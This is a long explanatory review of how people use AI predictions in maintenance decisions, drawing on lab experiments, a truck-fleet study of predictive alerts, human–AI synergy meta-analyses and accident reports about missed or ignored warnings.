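The same research group also studied a much less reliable system. In a project called Humanism, 53 engineering students supervised an order-picking line where a person and a robot filled separate orders from shared stock. When the robot might run out of a product, it requested a transfer from the person's stock. It checked only its own stock, not the warehouse, so the transfer could be unnecessary.

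The researchers varied whether the message disclosed that the robot hadn't checked the warehouse. They also varied whether it left out the human colleague's workload, showed that the colleague was less busy than the robot, or showed that the colleague was busier.

Information about the colleague had a large effect. The odds of accepting the request were more than eight times as high when the message didn't mention the colleague's workload as when it showed that the colleague was busier. (Multiplying the odds by eight would raise an acceptance rate from 33% to 80%.) Participants were also more likely to accept when the robot disclosed its blind spot and the colleague had time to spare than when the robot didn't disclose it and the colleague was busy. They seem to have responded more to the trouble a transfer would cause than to the chance that it was pointless.

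In *How Humans Comply With a (Potentially) Faulty Robot* (Simon, Guérin and colleagues, 2023), task performance and completion time varied with the information shown, but mental workload did not change.

In one experiment, participants planned future work with a ship scheduler they knew was 90% reliable. In the other, a robot with an incomplete view made requests during the work, and participants didn't know how reliable it was. Yet in both, what participants learned about the consequences strongly affected their choices. In maintenance, a planner who learns that the technicians are overloaded may refuse a proposal for that reason, even if the forecast is sound. That could well be the right decision, but an engineer who reads the refusal as distrust of the model would try to fix the wrong problem.

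### When do explanations help?

Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing why a model gave a particular answer. Some models, such as a short list of rules about vibration and temperature, are simple enough for a person to follow. For more complicated models, a common method estimates how far each reading moved the forecast from a typical value.

Suppose a typical engine at hour 60 has 55 hours left. The explanation might show that this engine's vibration lowered the estimate by 24 hours, its oil temperature lowered it by 8 and its recent oil change added 2, giving the forecast of 25 hours. This describes how the model reached its answer, not necessarily what is happening in the engine. The explanation will look just as convincing if the vibration sensor is faulty. But a chief engineer who knows that the sensor is new can see that most of the reduction depends on it, and can check the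 reading before stopping the engine. An operator who doesn't know about the sensor may become more confident without being better informed.

Adding detail can also undo the benefit of an explanation. Chen and colleagues describe two experiments in which participants guided a convoy with help from a program called RoboLeader, which recommended route changes. It gave either no reason, a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", or the reason plus the age of the report (such as one hour). In the first experiment, giving the reason made participants less likely to follow recommendations uncritically, and they chose better routes. Adding the age of the report cancelled these benefits, perhaps because participants didn't know what to make of it, since fog reported an hour earlier could have cleared or thickened.

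In the second experiment, participants also had information about both routes, and the reasons brought no clear benefit. When given reasons, people prone to complacency did worse than people who weren't. A maintenance engineer might well want to know how old a vibration reading is, but it would probably help to add what its age implies, for example that the bearing has run at full load since the measurement.

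The wider evidence is more encouraging. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on safety-critical tasks. In six of them, people responded to proposals, much as a maintenance planner does. Three of these found that greater transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, and one found no such effect. None of the six found that it changed workload. The effect on speed was mixed.

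None of the 17 experiments concerned maintenance, and over half came from military research. Twelve tested people who weren't experts in the task, mostly students or local residents. An expert might need less explanation than a student, or might get more from it by comparing it with experience, so it is hard to know which way using non-experts biases the results.

One study in the review did use experts, licensed operators of nuclear power plants, and it suggests that the position of the information on the screen matters. In two of its experiments, the displays showed the automation's actions beside the components concerned or announced them aloud. With this information, operators had a lower workload, responded faster and detected more problems. In a third experiment, separate displays showed the actions of automation that ran the whole plant, and operators with these displays detected fewer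 process deviations. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant, although the type of automation had also changed. For a maintenance planner, this is a reason to put the explanation beside the proposed date in the maintenance management system instead of in a separate program.

### Stakes and checking

An explanation may also change how often people check the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants chose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission with advice from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. They could verify the advice with a calculator for a financial penalty. The researchers varied the money at stake in each decision and the transparency of the aid.

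When more was at stake, participants verified the advice more often and were more likely to reject it when it was wrong, though they reported a higher workload. Greater transparency led them to verify the advice less often and removed the extra time they had spent on high-stakes decisions, but it didn't make their decisions more accurate.

The effect of higher stakes gives some support for showing risks to maintenance staff. But these participants could pay to find out whether the advice was wrong, while the students in the Seanatic experiment had to judge from what was on the screen. A risk warning would probably work better alongside a way to check the advice, such as a button that requests an inspection.

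Loft and colleagues consider the drop in verification a benefit because people saved effort without losing accuracy. A shipping company has more reason to be cautious, because it also needs those inspections to judge the system's forecasts.

### How should uncertainty appear on the screen?

How a screen presents a forecast's uncertainty affects how an operator can use the forecast. In *Playful Probes for Design Interaction with Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Andrade and colleagues (2022) asked workshop participants to solve an aircraft maintenance scheduling puzzle. The puzzle included estimates of remaining useful life at 90% confidence, which the researchers chose to provoke discussion about uncertainty.

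The workshop led to several recommendations. Displays should show remaining useful life as a probability distribution, not as a fixed value or a box plot. All estimates should use the same confidence level, because a bearing with a 50% range looks more predictable than one with a 90% range even if the two forecasts are equally uncertain. The software should treat the estimates as flexible, unlike legal due dates, and should allow planners to schedule work after the estimated end of life. The workshop was a design exercise and didn't measure whether these recommendations lead to better schedules.

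The heavily used ship's engine has a 90% chance of failing between about hour 69 and hour 101, but the chief engineer can't easily work out from this range how risky it is to wait for port. The software could instead show the chance of failure for each option: 6% by hour 70, 24% by hour 78 and 93% by hour 100. Even this may not be enough, because Tan and Basten's players saw the exact chance of failure and still paid too little attention to its cost. The screen should probably show the cost next to the probability.

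Experiments outside maintenance suggest that showing a system's uncertainty helps most when someone has to choose between options. Chen and colleagues describe two studies in which students reviewed plans for groups of unmanned vehicles. They did best with the most complete display, which included the system's uncertainty, although they took longer to respond in the second study. In another experiment, people watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies. Showing the robot's projections helped them understand and predict what it was doing, but adding its uncertainty did not help further.

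The right amount of detail also depends on the job. Another recommendation from the aircraft workshop was that the planner should not be responsible for decisions about the plane's technical state. The planner therefore needs dates, probabilities and the effect on the rest of the fleet, while the engineer who judges whether a component is sound needs the vibration trace. Showing both of them everything would make the screen slower to read without helping either much.

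### Evidence from maintenance staff

Research on explainable AI in maintenance has grown quickly, but few good studies have tested it with maintenance workers. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) reviewed 63 journal articles published between 2019 and early 2025. It concludes that a highly accurate model isn't enough and that explanations should fit the workflow and mental demands of maintenance staff. It also found few empirical studies of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in this role. A chatbot could answer a technician's follow-up questions, which a fixed chart can't do, but it might also give a fluent explanation of a reading from a broken sensor.

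In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) tested explanations with three experienced press-line operators from a car manufacturer. The operators used two interfaces to respond to four simulated faults based on data from a real hydraulic press. One interface showed only warnings and error codes. The other added the cause, an indication of confidence and a recommended action.

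Apak reports that the operators worked harder to interpret the bare warnings and that their trust in the system varied more, so they sometimes followed it and sometimes hesitated. With the fuller interface, their trust was steadier and they were more aware of the situation. Apak recorded decision accuracy and response time but gives no figures for either, so the experiment can't show whether the operators made better decisions with the fuller interface. They also saw the same faults with both interfaces and could have remembered some of them. The fuller interface recommended an action, so it may have helped by telling the operators what to do, whether or not they used the explanation.

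Apak also observed that operators under time pressure could disapprove of an apparently correct warning if it disrupted production or didn't suit conditions on the shop floor. Explaining the cause of the fault wouldn't remove that objection. An operator in the middle of a production run may find it more useful to have an estimate of how long the press can safely keep going.

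## Do professional technicians decide better with AI predictions?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or volunteers, and a wrong decision didn't leave them with a broken machine. In *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, Harris and Yellen (2024) studied several hundred professional technicians on the job at a large US truck fleet, before and after their employer bought software that predicts engine breakdowns. They estimate that the software saved $240 to $480 per truck a year by helping technicians avoid unnecessary repairs.

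### A fleet before and after the alerts

The fleet belongs to an unnamed company that makes and distributes consumer goods. A typical technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks. Each day, a truck produces about 4,000 sensor measurements and about 10 fault codes, which its onboard computer issues when a reading breaks a factory-set rule. Technicians can see all of this data but can't keep up with it, and they say that an extremely high share of the fault codes are false alarms.

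In March 2020 the company bought a tool that Harris and Yellen call PredictFix. It raises an alert when the data indicate a high risk of a particular problem, such as an overheating engine or a coolant leak. The fleet's managers labelled each type of alert as high or medium severity. PredictFix uses only measurements and codes that the technicians could already see, so it makes the data easier to interpret but adds no new information about the truck. It doesn't account for costs or recommend a repair.

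The study compares about six months before the introduction with a twenty-month period that began a year after it. It covers about 700 trucks and counts only repairs that technicians chose to do, not scheduled services. Each observation is one truck in one week (a truck-week).

High-severity alerts predicted breakdowns well, appearing in 21.4% of truck-weeks with a breakdown and only 2.3% of those without one. Medium-severity alerts were less accurate than the data would have allowed.

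Harris and Yellen compared how technicians responded to the same warning signs before and after they began receiving alerts. They trained a model to imitate PredictFix and ran it on data from before the alerts to find the weeks in which PredictFix would have raised a high-severity alert. In those weeks, technicians had been 8.3 percentage points more likely to do a repair than in the week before, so they had spotted some of the trouble on their own. Once they received alerts, the increase was 26.3 points. The estimated effect of the alert is therefore 18.0 points, which is large given that technicians repair only 10.5% of trucks in an average week. For medium-severity alerts, the effect was about 5 points.

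Yet the fleet's overall record hardly changed. The weekly repair rate was 10.8% before and 10.5% after, and the breakdown rate rose from 1.4% to 1.7%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the breakdown estimate is imprecise and is consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about half.

The pandemic had also made repairs more expensive. The average repair bill rose by $128, or about a fifth, and workshops had 12% more open work orders per truck. When repairs cost more, technicians should tolerate more risk before making them. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the effect of the alerts with the effect of higher costs.

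### Separating beliefs from costs

Whether a truck should be repaired depends on the cost of the repair as well as the risk of a breakdown, so an observer can't tell why a technician left a truck alone. The technician may think the risk is only 4%, or may think it is 12% but have a full workshop, which makes the repair too costly at that risk.

Harris and Yellen separate the two explanations roughly as follows:

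1. They look at how repair decisions change with the workshop's backlog, its location, the month and local wages when the trucks are in the same condition. A busy workshop doesn't make an engine more likely to fail, so these differences show the effect of cost.
2. They look at how decisions change with fault codes and sensor readings when costs are the same. These differences show which trucks the technicians consider risky.
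3. They set the scale of the beliefs by assuming that technicians are right about the average risk and think that at least one kind of truck has no risk.
4. They add the effect of a repair on later weeks, since a truck repaired now is less likely to need another repair soon.
5. They do all this separately for the periods before and after the introduction, and compare the estimated beliefs with the breakdowns that occurred.

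The method's most important assumption is that the recorded data include everything technicians know about the risk of a breakdown. Harris and Yellen find this plausible because the data are so detailed. They also assume that a repair resets the engine's condition, that technicians know what repairs cost and how a truck's condition tends to change, and that every breakdown costs the same. The method can recover technicians' beliefs about risk even if they don't share the company's goals.

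### Where the saving came from

The study measures the technicians' judgement by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve shows how many breakdowns a forecaster catches, and how many healthy trucks the forecaster wrongly flags, at each alarm threshold. The AUC is the chance that the forecaster gives a higher risk to a random truck-week with a breakdown than to a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

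| | Technicians without alerts | Technicians with alerts | Benchmark model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.598 | 0.704 | 0.779 |
| Truck-weeks with a wrong decision | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Yearly cost per truck above the benchmark | $283 | $43 | $0 |

The benchmark is a machine-learning model that Harris and Yellen trained on the fleet's data. The bottom two rows come from simulations of 500,000 truck-years for each column, all using the earlier period's repair costs. The simulations use the benchmark's risk estimates as the true risks, so its decisions are correct by definition.

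The alerts closed about 59% of the gap in AUC between the technicians and the benchmark. They saved $240 of a possible $283 per truck, or 85%. These dollar figures assume a breakdown costs $5,000, the low end of the range fleet staff suggested. At the high end, $10,000, the saving doubles to $480. An earlier version of the study, summarised in Harris's *Essays in Industrial Organization*, used a different estimation method and found that the tool closed 79% of the cost gap.

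In both versions, the whole saving came from lower repair costs. In the 2024 simulation, those costs fell by about $300 per truck a year, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. At $5,000 per breakdown, that is roughly one extra breakdown a year for every 80 trucks. The managers had bought PredictFix to find trucks that were about to fail, but it was more useful for showing technicians which trucks they could leave alone. Without alerts, technicians overestimated the risk by at least 10 percentage points in 2.2% of truck-weeks, and some of these mistakes led to expensive, needless repairs. With alerts, such mistakes were extremely rare.

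The absence of an alert could be more useful than an alert. In the later period, a breakdown occurred in about 14% of truck-weeks with a high-severity alert and in about 1.4% of those without one. The overall rate was 1.7%, so for an ordinary truck the absence of an alert changes the estimated risk very little. It matters more for a truck whose fault codes look alarming. If a technician would otherwise have put the risk at 12%, and it is really close to 1.4%, seeing no alert could prevent a repair that isn't worth its cost. It doesn't prove that the truck is sound, because nearly four-fifths of breakdowns happened in weeks without a high-severity alert.

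### How reliable is the estimate?

The company didn't try the alerts in randomly chosen workshops first, so the study can't rule out other reasons for the improvement. It adjusts for changes in repair costs, but if technicians had also become more experienced or better trained, the estimated effect of PredictFix would include any resulting improvement. The study also covers a single firm, and the pandemic began as the company introduced the alerts.

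The assumption that technicians have no private knowledge of the risk is questionable. A technician may hear a knock that no sensor records, or learn from a driver that the truck has been hard to start. The model would treat a repair made for such a reason as unusually cheap rather than as good judgement. It also tests beliefs against breakdowns only in truck-weeks without a repair, so the test would miss cases where technicians used what they had heard to repair trucks that were about to fail.

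The estimate of technicians' beliefs without alerts also uses less data than the estimate with alerts (4,406 truck-weeks versus 16,925). A less precise estimate would usually rank trucks less accurately, even if the technicians had been equally good in both periods, so some of the rise in AUC could come from the larger sample.

Harris and Yellen also suggest that alerts may change how technicians expect others to judge them. A cautious technician might once have done extra repairs to avoid blame for a breakdown. Now, if PredictFix raised no alert, the technician has a defence. This would reduce repairs without making technicians better at recognising a failing engine, though a company might still welcome the saving.

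The dollar figures need particular care because the simulated repair costs include obstacles inferred from behaviour, such as a missing part or a crowded workshop. Some of the saving would therefore never appear in the company's accounts. The figures also don't deduct the price of the software. The finding that technicians became better at ranking trucks by risk is more secure, because it doesn't depend on the assumed cost of a breakdown or on technicians being right about the average risk. However, it still assumes that they have no private knowledge.

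A trial that introduced the alerts at some workshops before others, in random order, would resolve most of these doubts. It could also show whether new technicians gain more than experienced ones, which the trucking study leaves open. Harris's CV (2025) lists a project about which workers benefit from AI as work in progress, and still describes the trucking study as a working paper.

### Were technicians right to ignore alerts?

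Technicians repaired the truck in the same week after only 36.6% of high-severity alerts. Many of the refusals were probably sensible, so the low rate does not necessarily show underreliance.

In the later period, the average repair was worth doing only if the risk of a breakdown was above about 11.5%, and this threshold varied widely with costs. The observed risk in weeks with a high-severity alert was about 14%, so a repair of average cost was only just worthwhile and an expensive one wasn't. The true risk was probably somewhat higher, because some repairs prevented the breakdowns that the alerts had predicted. Some of the refusals were therefore probably mistakes, but the study doesn't assess them individually.

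Technicians would still need discretion even if the alerts made perfect use of the data. Suppose an alert appears whenever the risk is above 10%, and only then. If a cheap repair is worth doing at any risk above 5%, an alert is enough to justify it, but without an alert the risk could be 1% or 9%. If an expensive repair is worth doing only above 15%, the absence of an alert is enough to rule it out, but with an alert the risk could be 11% or 40%. When the alert system doesn't determine the choice, the technician has to look at the truck's data as well.

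Ignoring predictions can be expensive. The trade publication Government Fleet describes a pilot in Long Beach, where the software firm Pitstop counted 147 tow or road calls and said the city could have avoided much of the cost by acting on Pitstop's predictions. The city did save money in one case, when a prediction in December 2022 identified dozens of parked hybrid vehicles at risk of dead batteries. But Pitstop was assessing its own product, and working out the net savings requires knowing how many healthy vehicles the technicians would have had to inspect, as well as which breakdowns the predictions might have prevented.

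People may also depart from advice for reasons that have little to do with the system giving it. *How field service technicians adapt to and shape their work practices*, a three-year case study of digitally enabled maintenance, found that some technicians did what managers intended, while others adapted the new practices or resisted them. They generally tried to preserve the principles behind how they already worked, often with limited awareness of the effects elsewhere. A technician who always inspects an engine before ordering a part may therefore delay an urgent repair to do the inspection first, without having judged whether the alert is right.

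### When do people with AI outperform either alone?

The trucking study shows that technicians probably decide better with AI than without it, which researchers call augmentation. It didn't test for synergy, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either could alone, because the company didn't have software make the repair decisions by itself.

The 2024 meta-analysis mentioned earlier, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, makes both comparisons. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pools the results of 106 experiments, in which the AI was mostly of the traditional, non-generative kind. The same researchers have since built an automated successor. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and the October 2026 run covers 420 papers. Almost none of the experiments are the same, but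 the results are similar:

| People with AI compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures are differences in average performance, measured in standard deviations. A difference of +0.53 means that a typical person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. The −0.35 means that adding the weaker partner made the stronger one's results worse.

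According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the loss disappeared when the 2024 analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that people were getting better at using AI. The 2026 result gives little support for such an improvement, at least for generative AI. That result rests on only 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, and these varied widely. The researchers also did only small checks of the AI agents' work.

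The averages also combine very different results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 when people were stronger alone, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger alone. Perhaps people who are better at a task can also tell when to take advice, while people who are worse at it overrule good advice too often. The type of task also mattered, with losses on average when people made decisions and gains when they created content.

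Predictions have not always helped professionals in other fields. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same evidence. Harris and Yellen cite two studies of judges who used risk scores for defendants, and neither found that the scores improved outcomes such as public safety. The truck technicians may have gained more because they had far too much data to read. Each of the 50 trucks produced 4,000 measurements a day, whereas a radiologist looks at every scan.

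### Does maintenance meet the conditions for synergy?

A technician and an AI system can decide better together than either does alone only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the software gets 20 decisions in 100 wrong and the technician gets 30 wrong. If the technician's 30 mistakes include all 20 of the software's, choosing between their answers can yield at most 80 correct decisions, the same as the software alone. If only 6 mistakes overlap, someone who always knew which answer to trust could get 94 right. The actual gain would be smaller because nobody always knows which answer is right.

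*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows how human and AI errors must be related for combining their predictions to help, and the requirements can be surprisingly strict. Current models did not meet these requirements across a range of real-world forecasting tests. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect.

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, are more optimistic about tasks like maintenance. They expect the largest gains in complex, uncertain tasks where the errors of people and AI can offset each other, and they include prediction and diagnosis among the most promising. This seems to conflict with the 2024 meta-analysis, which they cite and which found an average loss on decision tasks. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a diagnosis can be complex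 and uncertain even when the person has nothing to add.

Whether a technician can add something depends on the part of the decision. PredictFix and the technicians use the same data to judge the risk, so their errors probably overlap, and the software can process far more of it. Even with alerts, the technicians had a lower AUC than the benchmark model alone, the same pattern of augmentation without synergy that the meta-analyses found. The comparison is a little unfair to the technicians, because the researchers trained the benchmark on the fleet's own breakdown records, while the technicians received only alerts at two levels of severity.

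Technicians know things that affect costs, such as whether a part is out of stock or three trucks are already waiting, and PredictFix uses none of this information. The software estimates the risk and the technician weighs it against the cost, so each does a separate part of the job. Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons, but they caution that other features of those experiments might explain this. Gonzalez and colleagues also recommend giving each partner the work it does better, but note that much of the evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and prototypes.

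Maintenance therefore seems to meet the conditions best when the technician has knowledge about costs or the machine that the software lacks. If the company connected PredictFix to its records of parts, wages and open work orders, the software could compare the risk with the cost by itself, and the technician would add only knowledge that nobody had recorded. A fleet operator could measure the value of that knowledge by letting such software make the repair decisions for a random sample of low-risk trucks, then comparing their total costs with those of similar trucks whose technicians decided with the same forecasts.

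## How can shared maintenance decisions lead to accidents?

The truck technicians made better decisions on average once they had alerts, but a rare bad decision can still kill someone. Accident investigators reconstruct such decisions in detail, so their reports can show how people miss or mishandle signs that a machine is failing.

There appears to be no documented accident from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI system had advised on the maintenance. This is weak evidence that the advice is safe, because few firms use it and an investigator may record that a service was overdue without asking what software proposed the date. The accidents in this section all involve conventional monitoring, such as oil samples and track signals. They show how a machine's warnings can fail to reach the organisation that runs it, but not how risky AI advice is. Investigators study failures, so their reports can't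 show how often the same arrangements worked.

### When a missed fault looks like good health

Suppose a bearing in the ship's engine is cracking in a way that barely changes its vibration. The model has never had data on this kind of crack, so the system raises no alert. The chief engineer takes this to mean that the engine has no faults, when it means only that the system has found none of the faults it can detect. The engineer therefore skips an inspection that would have found the crack, and the bearing fails at sea.

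Something similar may have happened before a transformer caught fire on 20 March 2025 at North Hyde, an electricity substation in west London. More than 71,000 customers lost power, and Heathrow Airport closed. In its *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, traced the fire to a bushing, one of the insulated connections that carry current into the transformer. Moisture had most likely entered the bushing and caused a short circuit.

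The transformer's owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, scored its transformers every year from 0 (new) to 100 (worn out). This one had been in service since 1968 but scored only 12.7. The score left out the bushings because crews can replace them separately. That makes sense for deciding when to buy a new transformer, but a planner who used the score to judge the risk of fire would have badly underestimated it.

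The extra checks had a similar gap. From December 2022, the company required a radio-interference survey and a thermal inspection every three months because it knew the transformer's maintenance would soon be overdue. The last checks, in December 2024, raised no concerns. NESO concluded that they could not have detected the moisture itself, although they might have detected problems it caused.

The more faults a check misses, the less a clean result lowers the risk of failure. If 5% of bushings like this one are about to fail, a clean result from a check that catches 90% of such faults and never raises a false alarm lowers the risk to about 0.5%. If the check catches only 10% of them, the risk is still about 4.5%, though the maintenance log entry looks the same.

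### Postponements that nobody checks

A scheduler can also endanger a crew by proposing a series of small delays. Suppose the chief engineer has accepted the 2% risk of moving the lightly used engine's service from hour 100 to hour 130. Then another job takes priority, and the scheduler proposes hour 150. This second delay is shorter than the first, but it raises the risk of failure to about 25%. An operator who compares each new date only with the last one could easily miss this increase.

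At North Hyde, people made the postponements without any AI. The transformer's last basic maintenance was in July 2018, and NESO lists what happened to each later attempt:

| Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Riskier work elsewhere took priority |
| October 2022 | A neighbouring transformer developed a problem |
| September 2024 | A defect at another substation meant that North Hyde had to stay in service |
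| May 2025 | The company moved the work to November 2025 to make better use of its resources |

Each reason was sensible on its own. In 2023 the company also lengthened the normal interval from four years to five, which moved the due date from March 2023 to March 2024 even though no one had worked on the transformer.

The delays were dangerous because oil from the bushing that later failed had already shown the highest category of moisture in July 2018. Under the company's guidance, this meant "an imminent fault", and the transformer should have stayed out of service until staff replaced the bushing or put other protection in place. Staff recorded the reading but didn't take the required action. In 2020 the company issued a clearer procedure for oil samples, but it didn't require anyone to review the old results.

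Basic maintenance didn't include oil sampling, so doing the work on time might not have prevented the fire. But according to NESO, the maintenance would have taken the transformer out of service, giving staff a chance to take another sample. The 2022 decision to defer the work was also an opportunity to notice the old reading.

The transformer ran for more than six and a half years after the "imminent" warning. A machine that keeps running after a warning may still be faulty, especially if nobody has repaired it, but someone who came across the reading in 2024 might well have thought it was a false alarm.

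An AI scheduler could make this sort of mistake faster than people do if its data included maintenance dates but not oil samples. If it had both, a simple rule, with no forecast, could stop it from proposing a postponement while a serious finding was still open.

National Grid says it has since reviewed its oil sampling process and results from end to end. An independent audit of 20 substations, described in the energy regulator Ofgem's *National Grid Electricity Transmission*, was broadly favourable about how the company manages the condition of its equipment. Even so, Ofgem (2026) asked the company to review how it escalates deferred maintenance and to monitor whether deferred jobs get done.

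Postponing maintenance isn't reckless in itself. In June 2009 a Washington Metro train hit the back of another, killing nine people. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a report by US transport accident investigators at the NTSB, found that five of the six cars on the striking train had overdue repairs, several of them to the brakes. Managers had decided that the cars could keep running until the parts arrived. A signalling problem caused the collision. The brakes had worked normally, and the investigators ruled out the condition of the cars as a cause.

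### Warnings that people learn to ignore

The Metro kept its trains apart with track circuits, which send a signal along a stretch of rail to a receiver. A train's wheels divert the signal, so when the receiver gets nothing, the control system treats the stretch as occupied. Engineers call this fail-safe because a broken cable also cuts off the signal and stops traffic.

A fault in the electronics near Fort Totten station produced a false signal that matched the real one, so the receiver registered an empty track when a train was on it. For five days the circuit missed almost every train that crossed it. On 22 June a train moving slowly in heavy traffic stopped entirely within the faulty stretch. The control system could no longer detect it and commanded the train behind to travel at 55 mph.

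The control centre's software had an alarm for lost trains, and the five days of failures would have set it off repeatedly. But the software generated about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the network, or one every 75 seconds. Roughly 5,000 were for circuits that showed a train where there was none, and 3,000 for circuits that seemed to have lost one. The alarms cleared automatically, and nobody had to acknowledge them. The NTSB found it unclear how controllers were supposed to respond, and concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" them. It did not expect controllers in that position to have foreseen the collision.

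That conclusion fits Chancey and Handley's experiment, in which false alarms reduced compliance. Many maintenance crews would probably recognize the pattern. Technicians investigate the first few alerts and find nothing wrong. They start leaving later alerts until the end of the shift, then stop looking at them. Eventually they miss a true alert because it looks just like the others. Even a good detector can cause this when failures are rare, as in the earlier factory example.

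The Washington case is weaker evidence for the effect than the experiment is. The investigators inferred that the controllers had become desensitised but didn't measure how the controllers' responses changed as alarms accumulated. Controllers without clear instructions might have done nothing even if they had received 8 alarms a week instead of 8,000. A firm that halves its false alerts but doesn't tell anyone what to do with the rest may therefore see little improvement.

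Complacency is the opposite problem, in which people stop checking a system because it has nearly always been right. The Washington investigators cite research on complacency, similar to the experiments Lee and See describe, to explain why the driver of the second train would have trusted the signals when they returned after a brief stop. But they also found that once the stopped train came into full view, even the emergency brake could not have prevented a collision. The driver's trust explains the train's speed, but even a sceptical driver would have had no reason to suspect that the track was occupied.

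Turning off unreliable alarms creates a different danger. On 18 January 2026, two trains derailed near Adamuz in southern Spain and 45 people died. According to Spanish press accounts of a Civil Guard report, cited by Euronews (2026), the signalling system had logged an electrical change consistent with a broken rail the evening before. The system was not set up to raise an alarm for such a change because the signal was too unreliable.

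This account is in dispute. In Ara's *The Adamuz track broke 22 hours before the accident*, sources at Adif, which manages the track, say that such a change can have other causes and that the system exists only to locate trains. In Ara's *The president of Adif casts doubt on the Civil Guard's report*, Adif's president says that the police misinterpreted technical data. In January, the official rail investigators' working hypothesis was that the rail had broken before the derailment, but Jackson reports in *Railway Gazette* that they called it provisional.

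If the Civil Guard is right, an alarm might have saved lives. But if the railway raised an alarm for every small change in voltage, its controllers could soon face too many alarms, as those in Washington did. One compromise is to keep weak signals off the main screen and have an engineer review them regularly. After the 2009 collision, the Metro's engineers began reviewing records of trains that the detection system had lost twice a day. A daily review would come too late for a bearing about to seize, but it suits faults that develop more slowly.

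### Warnings that reach the wrong person

A correct warning that someone takes seriously may still not lead to the right decision. Suppose a night-shift technician receives an alert about a ship's engine but has no authority to shut the engine down. The technician emails the fleet office ashore. The fleet manager has the authority but doesn't know what the reading means, so he or she asks the manufacturer. The manufacturer's engineer knows what the reading means but thinks it came from a different part, and sends back advice for the wrong problem.

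The loss of the helicopter G-REDL followed much the same pattern. On 1 April 2009, its main gearbox failed over the North Sea and the rotor came off. All 16 people on board died, according to AAIB (2009), a bulletin from Britain's air accident investigators. AAIB's *Report on the Accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011) found that a fatigue crack had caused a gear to break.

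The gearbox contained magnetic detectors, which catch metal particles that gears and bearings shed as they wear. On 24 March, eight days before the accident, the monitoring system recorded 667 warnings from the detector in the module that later failed. Nobody investigated them, because the computer on the ground displayed no alert. The investigators noted that the computer's summary screens do not show an alert if the card carrying the flight data has not been closed down correctly.

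According to the Flight Safety Foundation, maintenance staff saw an alert from this detector on 25 March and found a metal particle on it. The system also showed a possible trend in another part of the gearbox. The operator's engineers decided the problem was complex and asked the manufacturer for help, by email and in conversation.

The manufacturer based its recommendations on the mistaken belief that the maintenance staff had found small particles on a different detector, in the main part of the gearbox, and had already completed a particular maintenance task. That task included removing the module and examining a set of magnets inside it, which nobody did. The people who looked at the particle also mistook it for silver or cadmium plating. It had come from the gear that broke 36 flying hours later.

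After the one ambiguous sign of trouble on 25 March, the existing methods gave the engineers no further indication that the gear was deteriorating. The vibration data were reassuring because they showed no unusual trend in that module, but the AAIB found that vibration monitoring had only a limited ability to detect damage to this type of bearing.

The pilots had the authority to land, but they had none of this information. The helicopter had no cockpit alert for the detector. About three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure, the monitoring system recorded another particle warning, which the crew couldn't see. Two and a half seconds before the first cockpit warning, the co-pilot radioed that the helicopter was serviceable.

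The investigators listed the handling of the particle as a contributing factor and the fatigue crack as the cause. They couldn't fully establish why the crack had started, partly because they never recovered the section of the gear where it began. The missed inspection might therefore not have found the damage, but it was probably the best remaining chance to do so.

Having too few staff to pass on a system's warnings can also contribute to an accident. In February 2023 a freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. The railway had trackside detectors to find hot bearings. According to Progressive Railroading, the US rail regulator concluded that the railway's procedures for passing detector data to the train crew, and too few staff to do it, may have contributed to the accident. A better detector would still have depended on someone reading its output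 and calling the crew in time.

A more accurate forecast wouldn't have fixed the misunderstanding over G-REDL either. A maintenance advisory system could help by showing with each warning which sensor it came from and what staff have and haven't checked. It could also pass the warning to a second person if the first doesn't respond by a deadline. This works only if the organisation has decided who may ground the aircraft.

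### Repairs that introduce a fault

Acting on every warning isn't safe either, because maintenance itself can cause damage. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a healthy engine will fail at hour 85. The crew services it at hour 70 and refits a seal badly, which causes the engine to fail at hour 80. Because the model had predicted a failure at about that time, engineers may add the case to the training data as a correct prediction unless someone examines the seal.

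Frequent early servicing increases this risk. An engine serviced every 70 hours instead of every 100 needs about 43 more services in 10,000 running hours. If one service in 100 introduces a serious fault, the extra services cause about one more serious fault every 23,000 hours. The risk is well worth taking for an engine that would have failed at hour 85, but a healthy engine is exposed to it without any benefit.

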